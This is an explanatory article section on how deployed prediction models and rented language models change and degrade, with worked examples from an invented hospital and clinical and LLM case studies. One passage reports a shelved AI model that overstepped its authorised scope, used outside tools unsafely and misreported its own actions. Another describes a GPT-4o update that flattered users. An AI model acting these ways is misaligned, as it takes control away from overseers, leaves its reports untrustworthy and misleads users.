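These experiments used models from 2020 and changes the researchers made themselves. *TabReD* later found something similar with naturally occurring changes. It trained each model with 15 seeds, and scores generally varied more between seeds on data from a later period than on a random test set.

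Testing a model on the newest data means keeping those data out of training. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) examines the resulting lag as one reason why models developed with time-based splits often do worse. Developers may therefore follow the common practice of retraining on all the data after the test, which means they install a different model from the one they tested. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress-test result as applying only to the trained model that was tested, so the retrained model needs its own stress tests.

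### Four ways to strengthen the test

| Addition | What it can reveal | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later-period data | Decline between the training period and the test period | The newest cases are not available for training | Changes after the test period |
| Data from other sites | Dependence on one site's patients, equipment or habits | Agreements to share records, and work to match definitions | Faults in the hospital's own live data |
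| Stress tests | Failures under conditions the testers thought of | Time from people who know the work | Conditions nobody thought of |
| Silent trial | Faults in live data and software, and local performance | Months of delay, and staff to record outcomes | How staff react to alarms, and later change |

Data from other sites matter most when a hospital buys a model developed elsewhere. Many US hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers tested it and found poor discrimination and calibration. If a hospital builds a model only for its own use, failure at other sites may mean that the model depends on local habits, but that doesn't necessarily rule out using it locally.

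The invented hospital could stress-test its system by scoring each ward and language group separately, or by rerunning the test with a tenth of the blood results deleted. It could also change one detail that should not matter, such as the hour of admission, and count how many patients' alarms switch on or off. Such tests take little effort to run once someone has designed them. But D'Amour and colleagues found that models that did well on one stress test often did no better than other models on a different one, so a hospital has to test each condition it cares about. It also needs separate security tests for deliberate attacks.

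#### Running the model in silence

In a silent trial, or shadow trial, the system scores real cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The researchers chose the cutoff to give a sensitivity of about 90%, because the clinicians considered a missed case especially harmful. The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the old data.

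From August to December 2020, a separate team recorded the model's predictions while clinicians treated patients as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50. The model flagged all 523 kidneys, including 387 that were not obstructed. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, so it would have passed a test that set no limit on false alarms.

The researchers first suspected age, because the new patients were younger, and which kidney was affected. Adding both to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main fault was in the file format. The old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, so no further test on the old images could have found the fault. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before scoring them, the AUC rose to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model and, because they had already used these patients to repair it, ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUC reached 0.91.

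For the invented hospital, one silent month would supply about 500 deteriorating patients and narrow the interval around 80% to between 76.5% and 83.5%, but it would cover only one season. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a longer trial at a children's hospital, with results calculated monthly over six months and 1,052 admissions. Waiting also raises an ethical problem. Nobody acts on the alarms, so if the model catches patients whom the nurses miss, those patients go without its help until the trial ends.

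A silent trial also cannot show whether patients do better with the model, because nurses may ignore correct alarms or trust false ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, recommends following the silent phase with a study of how clinicians use the output, and then a randomised trial. Randomised trials are expensive, as *AI as an intervention* notes, so it makes sense to find problems such as a wrong file format before starting one.

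Hospitals have little agreed guidance on how to run the silent phase. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 suitable studies published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what had happened to the patients clinically. Systems that have passed a silent trial can therefore have undergone very different amounts of checking, so a buyer should ask where the labels came from.

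### A release that OpenAI refused

Developers of general-purpose AI also test models before release, and sometimes decide not to release one. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It also misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor.

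GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks unaided. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up at an obstacle. The model had improved on laziness but become worse at staying within scope. Averaging the two measures might have let the model pass, which is a reason to set a separate limit for each kind of failure.

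OpenAI set the bar and ran these tests itself, so the refusal is evidence that a developer will sometimes act on a failed test, but weaker evidence that the bar is high enough. Nearly two months later, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says Astra did well on a benchmark of professional work, but gives no result for staying within scope.

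### What the acceptance record should hold

Staff who check the model a year later will need a saved baseline to compare it with. Under Guan and colleagues' rule, performance has declined if the current score is below the baseline score minus an allowed margin. For the invented hospital, the baseline sensitivity is 80% and the margin is five percentage points, so the limit is 75%. A similar rule compares current inputs with a stored sample of earlier ones and needs no labels.

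| Entry | What the invented hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| System tested | Model version, cutoff, file formats, and how the software treats missing values |
| Baseline error rates | 160 of 200 true cases flagged and 3,420 of 3,800 non-cases left unflagged, with intervals and results by group |
| Input statistics | Average, spread and share of missing values for each blood test, and the ages of the patients |
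| Output statistics | 13.5% of patients flagged, and the distribution of predicted risks |
| Error limits | Sensitivity of at least 75% and specificity of at least 88% |
| Limits of use | Adults at this hospital, on the day of admission, with a full set of blood tests |
| Next test | A date, and the name of the person responsible |

Counts matter as much as percentages, because a reader who sees only "80%" cannot tell whether a later fall to 77% is larger than chance would produce.

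No formula gives the date of the first retest. The models in the Maryland study stayed effective for more than a year, but the outcome they predicted and the records they used differ from the invented hospital's. The hospital has no history of its own, so it might schedule the first retest at six months, or sooner if the laboratory, the software or the intake of patients changes.

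## Identifying what can change around a model after release

The hypothetical hospital does not change the model after the acceptance test, so the same inputs always produce the same score. If the model's error rates change by more than chance would explain, the cause is a change in the patients, in how the hospital records their data, or in what staff do with the scores.

### How a shift in the cases changes the errors

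Let x stand for everything the model receives about a patient, such as age and blood results, and y for the label, which is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if not. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and label among the hospital's patients. The expected error rate of an unchanged model is the total probability of the combinations it gets wrong, so the error rate can change only if P(x, y) changes.

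There are two ways to split the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) is how common each set of inputs is, and P(y | x), the probability of y given x, is the risk of deterioration for patients with those inputs. P(y) is how common deterioration is, and P(x | y) is how common each set of inputs is among patients with a given outcome.

In an input shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Guan and colleagues, who use the older name covariate shift, give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. Suppose the invented hospital takes over a clinic in a district with many recent immigrants. Of the 500 patients who deteriorate each month, 200 now speak little of the hospital's language, up from 100. The model catches 55% of these patients and 86% of the others. A patient with a given record is as likely to deteriorate as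 before, but the model now catches only about 369 of the 500, so its sensitivity falls from 80% to 74%, just below the hospital's limit.

An input shift can also improve a model's measured performance, if it brings more patients the model handles well. A model that gave every patient's true risk would stay calibrated through any input shift, because it predicts P(y | x), but it might become worse at telling patients apart. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease on new patients. The median AUC was 0.76 on the development data and 0.64 on the new patients. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the fall probably arose because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank by risk.

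In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so patients with the same record now have a different chance of counting as a case. A better treatment or a new definition of a case can cause this. Suppose the hospital has counted only transfers to intensive care as deterioration and now also counts emergency oxygen on the ward. This adds 100 cases a month, of which the model flags 30, so its sensitivity falls to 430 of 600, or 72%. The patients and the 1,350 alarms are the same as before, so monitoring only the inputs and alarms would not reveal the change.

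#### When deterioration becomes rarer

Prevalence shift uses the other split: P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call this label shift and give the example of flu, which is more common in some seasons than in others. Suppose a winter epidemic ends and deterioration in the invented hospital falls from 5% to 2% of admissions. Sensitivity and specificity depend only on what cases and non-cases look like, so they hold. Positive predictive value also depends on the prevalence, π:

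PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

At 5% this is 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.095), or about 30%. At 2% it is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or about 14%.

| Per 10,000 admissions | 5% deteriorate | 2% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 200 |
| True alarms | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms | 950 | 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.5% | 89.8% |

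Overall accuracy has gone up slightly, but nurses now answer about six false alarms for every true one, up from between two and three, and may start to ignore the alarms.

The predicted probabilities also become wrong. When prevalence falls from 5% to 2%, every patient's odds of deteriorating fall to about 0.39 times their old value, so a patient shown as having a 20% risk has about a 9% risk. P(y | x) has therefore changed too, and Dolin and colleagues list changes in prevalence among the causes of concept drift. The distinction is still useful because applying the same correction to everyone's odds repairs the probabilities after a pure prevalence shift, but not after a change in definition or treatment that affects some patients more than others.

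Real changes usually affect more than one part of the distribution. If deterioration became rarer because the hospital had started to admit people for routine procedures, the patients who did not deteriorate would look healthier than before, and specificity would probably rise. The formulas still help staff to ask which parts have changed.

### Changes that start inside the organisation

Many of the changes that harm a model are made by people in the same organisation who don't know the model exists. Suppose the invented hospital's laboratory renames the code for one blood test. On most wards the software recognises both names, but on one ward it finds no result under the old name and fills in the average. That ward has 100 of the 500 patients who deteriorate each month, and the model now catches 40 of those 100 instead of 80. Overall sensitivity drops from 80% to 72%. Nobody on the ward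 has a reason to complain, because the main effect they see is fewer alarms.

Other faults are easier to spot. If the laboratory switched its units for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, a healthy reading of about 1 would become about 88. The software might then flag most of the hospital's patients, and staff would report the problem within the hour. Guan and colleagues distinguish such sudden failures from gradual decline and warn that one extreme laboratory result can produce a confident but wrong prediction.

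Data feed faults change P(x) and P(y | x) together, so they do not match any of the formulas exactly. The patients and their outcomes are the same, but the recorded x no longer means what it did. For example, an average creatinine value used to indicate healthy kidneys, but after the fault it may mean that the software found no result.

Better equipment can have a similar effect. Van Calster and colleagues note that more careful measurement can make a model's predictions worse. If nurses used to estimate breathing rates by eye and the hospital buys sensors that count every breath, the readings will be more accurate, but the model may predict deterioration less well because it learned from the estimates.

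A model may also depend on equipment in ways that its developers did not intend. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractures with non-fractures in similar patients, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the images on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned which scanners and which kinds of order were associated with fractures. Such a model could become much less accurate if a hospital bought new scanners or sent urgent patients to a different scanner.

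Changed habits have the same effect. The invented hospital's doctors order a lactate test mainly for patients who worry them, and a new protocol that required it for everyone would remove that clue. Different staff may also fill in the same field differently. In a study of women with ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician. A follow-up survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, so a model that used this field could get worse when one of them retired.

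Finally, people start to use a model for patients it was not built for. Suppose the surgical wards ask for the alarms used on the medical wards. Surgical patients have abnormal blood results after an operation for reasons that may not signal danger, and the hospital's acceptance test did not measure how well the model interprets those results. Patient groups can differ substantially. Van Calster and colleagues report that 26% of patients with ovarian tumours at specialist cancer centres had a malignant one, compared with 10% at other centres. Every model they cite separated malignant from benign tumours better at the specialist centres.

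### When an alarm prevents what it predicts

The hospital bought the model so that its alarms would change what happens to patients. If a nurse answers an alarm and a doctor treats the patient early, the patient may recover. The record then shows a flagged patient who did not deteriorate, which is also what it shows after a false alarm.

Suppose early treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 400 true cases that the model flags each month. The records would then contain 300 deteriorating patients: the 200 who were flagged but deteriorated despite treatment, and the 100 whom the model missed. Measured sensitivity would be 200 of 300, or 67%, and positive predictive value would be 15%. If treatment prevented deterioration in three-quarters of the 400, measured sensitivity would fall to 50%, even though the model had flagged the same patients. A hospital that applied its 75% limit to these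 records would switch off the model because treatment had prevented deterioration in patients the model correctly flagged.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) describe this effect in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* and conclude that the more a model and the treatment it triggers improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a clinical example in which a model predicts that a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, will have low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not drop. Anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes concludes that the model overestimates risk.

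The number of missed patients helps distinguish real decline from successful treatment. When the invented model's sensitivity really fell from 80% to 70%, that number rose from 100 to 150. With successful treatment it stays at 100, as long as the hospital admits the same kind and number of patients. The timing also differs, because treatment prompted by the alarms cannot lower measured sensitivity until staff see them. If sensitivity drops sharply between the silent trial and the first month of live use, the hospital should check what it did for the flagged patients before concluding that the model has got worse.

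#### Predictions that come true because someone acted on them

A model's predictions can also influence outcomes in ways that make the model look accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In a hospital, if a model predicts that a patient will die whatever the doctors do, they may give less treatment, and the patient may die as a result. The death counts as a correct prediction, so the model's measured performance stays excellent. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* sets out when this happens, and finds that a fall in discrimination (how well the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients) after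 release may be a sign that the model is doing good. Stable performance is therefore weak evidence that a model benefits patients when its predictions guide their treatment.

In a silent trial, a model's predictions concern people but change nothing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, therefore goes too far in stating that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

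#### Why retraining may not settle

The usual response to a model that looks wrong is to train it again on recent records. Perdomo and colleagues asked what happens if an organisation keeps doing this while its predictions keep changing the outcomes. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using that model. Each round of retraining finds the settings that fit the cases produced by the previous model:

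θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest expected loss on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same settings, which means its predictions match the outcomes that follow when people act on them. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to such a model if the loss function meets certain smoothness and curvature conditions and a small change in the settings causes only a small change in the cases. Otherwise, retraining may never converge.

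The invented hospital could easily break the last condition. Suppose some patients deteriorate 40% of the time without early treatment and 20% of the time with it, and the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 25%. The first model correctly predicts a 40% risk for these patients, so the hospital treats them early and records a 20% deterioration rate. A model retrained on those records predicts 20%, so the hospital doesn't treat them early, and the recorded rate rises to 40%. Each retrained model fits the past records but is wrong about the month in which the hospital uses it, and in every second round these patients go without early treatment.

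If staff instead gave more treatment as the score rose, so that the observed risk was 40% minus half the score, successive predictions would be 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, settling near 27%. That figure would be stable and correct, but it would mislead a doctor who took it as the patient's risk without treatment, which would still be 40%. Lenert and colleagues recommend including treatment in the model so that it can distinguish patients who were never in danger from those whom doctors saved.

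### What the 91% figure counts

The most quoted figure for how often models get worse is 91%, often presented as the share of all AI models that degrade. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which simulated the ageing of models on old data.

The researchers collected 32 datasets, each covering several years. Fifteen recorded flight delays at US airports, 11 recorded share prices, four recorded delays for patients at a hospital's outpatient facilities, and two recorded temperature and humidity in Basel. Each task was to predict a number. The researchers chose datasets in which that number showed no abrupt changes, because they wanted to see whether models get worse even when the data shows no obvious warning signs.

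For each dataset they used four standard types of model: ridge regression (a linear method), random forests and XGBoost (which both combine many decision trees), and a neural network. They kept only good models, with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9 when trained. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains.

To measure how a model's error changes with age, the researchers picked a random date, trained the model on the year of data before it, and measured its mean squared error on test data from that time. Without retraining the model, they measured the error again on data from a random number of days later and divided the second error by the first, so a ratio of 2 means that the error doubled. They ran 20,000 of these simulated deployments and plotted the ratio against the model's age, with separate curves for the median and for the better and worse quarters of results.

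Vela and colleagues tested four types of model on 32 datasets, making 128 pairs, and report degradation "in 91% of cases", which is about 116 pairs. They do not give a numerical cutoff for degradation. Elsewhere in the paper they treat a model as accurate while its error stays below twice the original, but they do not say that the 91% uses this rule. The 91% may therefore include pairs whose error rose only slightly over several years alongside pairs whose error rose sharply.

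None of the 128 pairs was a system that an organisation relied on. Flights and share prices supplied 26 of the 32 datasets, and results for neighbouring airports or for shares in the same market are unlikely to be independent. The 91% therefore describes standard models left without retraining on these datasets, and is not an estimate for hospitals, image classifiers or AI in general. No good estimate for deployed systems seems to exist, and one would be hard to make. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US regulator, the FDA, included a plan for surveillance after release.

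#### How the models declined

The patterns of decline deserve more attention than the percentage. Some models got worse gradually, with errors that grew at most linearly. Others stayed accurate for a long time and then broke down. On one dataset, a neural network failed after about a year of good performance, while ridge regression trained on the same data remained accurate. In a third pattern, the median error barely changed but the gap between good and bad results widened, so a user who checked only the median would have seen little wrong. In other cases, errors clustered around a few values, which suggests that a model can switch between good and bad states.

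Some errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, even in airport and patient data with no visible seasonal pattern. On the weather data, a neural network's error had stronger cycles and higher peaks when it was trained on three months of records than when it was trained on a full year. A hospital that trained its model only on summer admissions would risk similar swings in error.

Vela and colleagues found that the same change in the data ruined one model and left another unharmed, so knowing that the data have changed is not enough to predict a failure. They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that changes in the data cannot fully explain, but an unchanged model makes the same errors on average unless P(x, y) changes. They screened for abrupt changes in the outcome, but the relation between inputs and outcome can change while the outcome looks steady, and gradual trends can also do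 damage. For example, a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price higher than any in that data. If the price keeps rising, the forest's errors will grow, whereas a linear model may follow the trend. This could account for some of the worst declines in model performance, though Vela and colleagues did not test it.

### What happened to clinical models over the years

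Medicine has longer records of individual models than most fields, and they show that a model's risk estimates can become less accurate even when it still ranks patients well. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models using data from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested each on patients from the following nine years. All the models kept ranking patients by risk about equally well, with an AUC of roughly 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk itself. The share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, and Davis and colleagues strongly linked the growing overestimation to changes in this rate.

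Prevalence shift explains how a model can lose calibration and still rank patients well. If every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, the order of patients stays the same, and AUC depends only on that order. The kidney data included other changes too, since the patients also became older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a more extreme example from a study of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. The study covered 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average predicted risk was 7.6%, almost three times the actual rate. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

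These averages allow a rough diagnosis. EuroSCORE's formula did not change, so its average prediction can only have risen because the recorded patients looked riskier, which is an input shift. Yet a smaller share of them died, so the risk for a patient with a given record must have fallen, which is a concept shift. The study suggests that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on risky patients, which fits both shifts. A surgeon who used the old predictions in 2011 might have refused operations that were reasonably safe.

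Some types of model may hold their calibration better than others, but the evidence conflicts, so a hospital cannot protect itself by choosing a method with a reputation for staying calibrated. In the kidney study, overestimation grew over time in the regression models and stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, built models with seven methods to predict deaths within 30 days. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that covers both outcomes, also reports less drift for random forests and neural networks. However, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed close to ideal calibration in later periods, while the tree-based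 models made predictions that were somewhat too extreme.

#### The Epic sepsis model was a poor fit from the start

The Epic Sepsis Model also performed poorly after release, but not necessarily because it had declined. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alarms for 18% of all patients.

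The test covered less than a year at one institution, and nobody had shown that the model once worked better there. The gap between claimed and measured accuracy came from how the developer had built and tested the model. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that the developer identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. Wong and colleagues used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after treatment began. A model can look good on the developer's test by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating, which is of little use to those doctors.

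Results at other hospitals also point to poor transfer. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2026, combined data on 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between results came from real differences rather than chance. A test on local patients before release would have revealed this problem, but waiting a year would not have.

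Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, however, one site needed a cutoff of 14 and another needed 37, and only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at those cutoffs had sepsis. A cutoff copied from another hospital could therefore have failed as soon as it was used.

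The researchers also considered feedback and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the switch. They argued that replacing one alarm with another would disturb staff habits less than introducing alarms for the first time. They collected their data immediately after each site adopted the new version, so the good results are evidence that the tuning worked, but it is too early to know how the tuned models will perform over time.

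### Where performance held, and why

A model's performance can hold steady for several years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a 2024 study of models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at different hospitals, found no significant change in AUC from year to year. Calibration did shift for some of the sepsis and delirium models, but decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of true alarms against the harm of false ones, showed that the shift had not made the models less useful.

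How much such a shift matters depends on how staff use a model. If nurses only need to know who is above the cutoff, miscalibration does little damage as long as it moves few patients across it. But when a doctor acts on the percentage itself, the full error affects the decision.

Some models have also worked at new sites. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review from October 2026, describes an intensive care model whose AUC stayed above 0.80 both in a later period and at other sites. It also describes a random forest with 20 inputs that worked moderately well at five Chinese hospitals and better after researchers refitted it locally. The review suggests that using few inputs and adjusting models locally matter more for transfer than complicated designs. Using fewer inputs may also reduce a model's exposure to data feed changes, since a laboratory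 or software supplier can change any field the model uses.

The surviving models used different algorithms, and time in use explains only part of why some models lasted and others failed. The Maryland mortality models lasted more than a year, while Vela and colleagues' neural network broke down after about the same time. More often, performance held because the outcome stayed about as common as before and the inputs kept their meaning, or because it was measured by AUC, which many changes do not affect. EuroSCORE, for example, would count as a success by AUC but a clear failure by calibration. This overall pattern comes from a few studies and has not been tested as a rule.

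A steady average may also hide a decline in performance for one group, as Dolin and colleagues warn. Suppose that after two years the invented model detects 357 of the 400 deteriorating patients who speak the hospital's language, up from 345, and 43 of the 100 who speak little of it, down from 55. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it now misses more than half of the smaller group.

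## Tracking changes to the model itself: updates, suppliers and AI agents

The invented hospital runs its deterioration model on its own computers, so the model changes only when the hospital changes it. Many organisations instead rent a large language model that runs on a supplier's computers, and their software sends requests to it through an API, an interface between programs. The supplier can alter the model or the software around it, so the same request may get a different answer next month even if the customer has changed nothing.

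Suppose the hospital also rents such a model to read nurses' notes. The model must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a patient is newly confused, which can be an early sign of serious illness. The hospital's software records "yes" as confusion and treats any other reply as "no".

### How a rented model changes

A supplier may put a different model behind an old name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many parameters. The company listed the switch in its public changelog, but a customer who did not read it would have noticed only that the answers were different.

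The supplier may also keep the same model but run it differently. For example, it can store the model's numbers at lower precision (quantisation), which saves money but can change some answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) argues that the cost of running large models gives hosting companies an incentive to do this or to substitute a smaller model.

Chat products also have a system prompt, which contains instructions that the supplier places before the user's request and that the user normally doesn't see. Changing a few lines of it can change every answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received answers from a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue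 employees and one on a bad update.

Suppliers also retire old versions, which forces customers to move to a new one whether or not they have tested it.

Finally, the model may depend on another program that changes. An assistant that answers from a document library uses a retriever to find relevant passages. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines questions for which an old retriever found a relevant passage and a newer one did not. Depending on the new retriever, 15% to 21% of these questions went from a right answer to a wrong one, and most of the others had wrong answers already. In 76 of the 79 cases where the model had answered correctly from the old passages, it answered wrongly from the new ones. These failures affected at most about 0.5% of all the questions for which the old retriever had found a relevant passage, so they would barely change an average score.

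### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of such changes, though it is now dated. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. The eight tasks included mathematics, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, programming and a medical exam. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

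| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Writes code that runs and passes its tests as delivered | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |

The two models often changed in opposite directions. GPT-4 got worse at identifying prime numbers while GPT-3.5 got better, and GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions while GPT-3.5 answered more.

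#### The prime-number test

An earlier version of the study attracted attention for a much larger drop. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But all 500 numbers on the test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a blog post published soon afterwards, reports a further test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. In most cases neither version did the divisions needed to check. The post concludes that the update changed which answer the model tended to guess, and that the earlier study gave no evidence of lost ability.

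Chen and colleagues' revised test, shown in the table, used 500 primes and 500 composites. The June version scored 51% because it answered "composite" about 99% of the time. The March version scored 84%, which guessing cannot explain. The blog post's result may differ partly because its composites had no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random, so more than half were probably even and easy to rule out as primes.

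Most of the fall on the revised test came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to reason step by step. The March version followed it, with replies averaging 638 characters, while the June version ignored it and gave replies averaging four characters. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. The criticism therefore still holds for the revised test, which does not measure whether the June version could have found the answers by reasoning step by step.

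#### Why a changed habit still breaks a product

For a customer, it may make little difference whether a model has lost an ability or only behaves differently. The June version of GPT-4 wrote better code than the March version. But it wrapped the code in formatting marks, even though the prompt asked for code only. A person could ignore the marks, but a program that ran the reply directly would crash. A product that relied on such a program would have gone from working about half the time to a tenth of the time.

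An update can also repair such a fault by accident. Chen and colleagues tested a program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions. Its share of exactly right answers rose from 1.2% with the March version of GPT-4 to 37.8% after an update, partly because the March version had often found the answer but put it in a format the program could not read.

In the hypothetical hospital, an update might make the model reply "Yes, the patient seems newly confused" instead of "yes". The software would record this as "no" and miss every confused patient. A nurse who read the replies would think the new version was at least as good as the old one.

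### What suppliers have reported since

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have each published accounts of changes that made their own products worse.

| What changed | What users saw | Dates in effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained GPT-4o with new reward signals, including users' ratings | Flattery, and support for users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans | 24–29 April 2025 |
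| Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers | Worse answers for some users | 5 August–18 September 2025 |
| Anthropic misconfigured some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 25 August–2 September 2025 |
| New Anthropic code exposed a compiler fault | Worse answers, because the system sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Late August–12 September 2025 |
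| Anthropic made Claude Code, its programming tool, reason less by default | Less intelligent answers | 4 March–7 April 2026 |
| A bug in Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | 26 March–10 April 2026 |
| Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its replies short | Worse code | 16–20 April 2026 |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the GPT-4o update got through testing. The update did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update mainly because users liked it, but users often like a model that agrees with them, so their approval was a poor test for sycophancy.

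OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

Anthropic needed much longer to find its faults in 2025. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations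 engineers could read.

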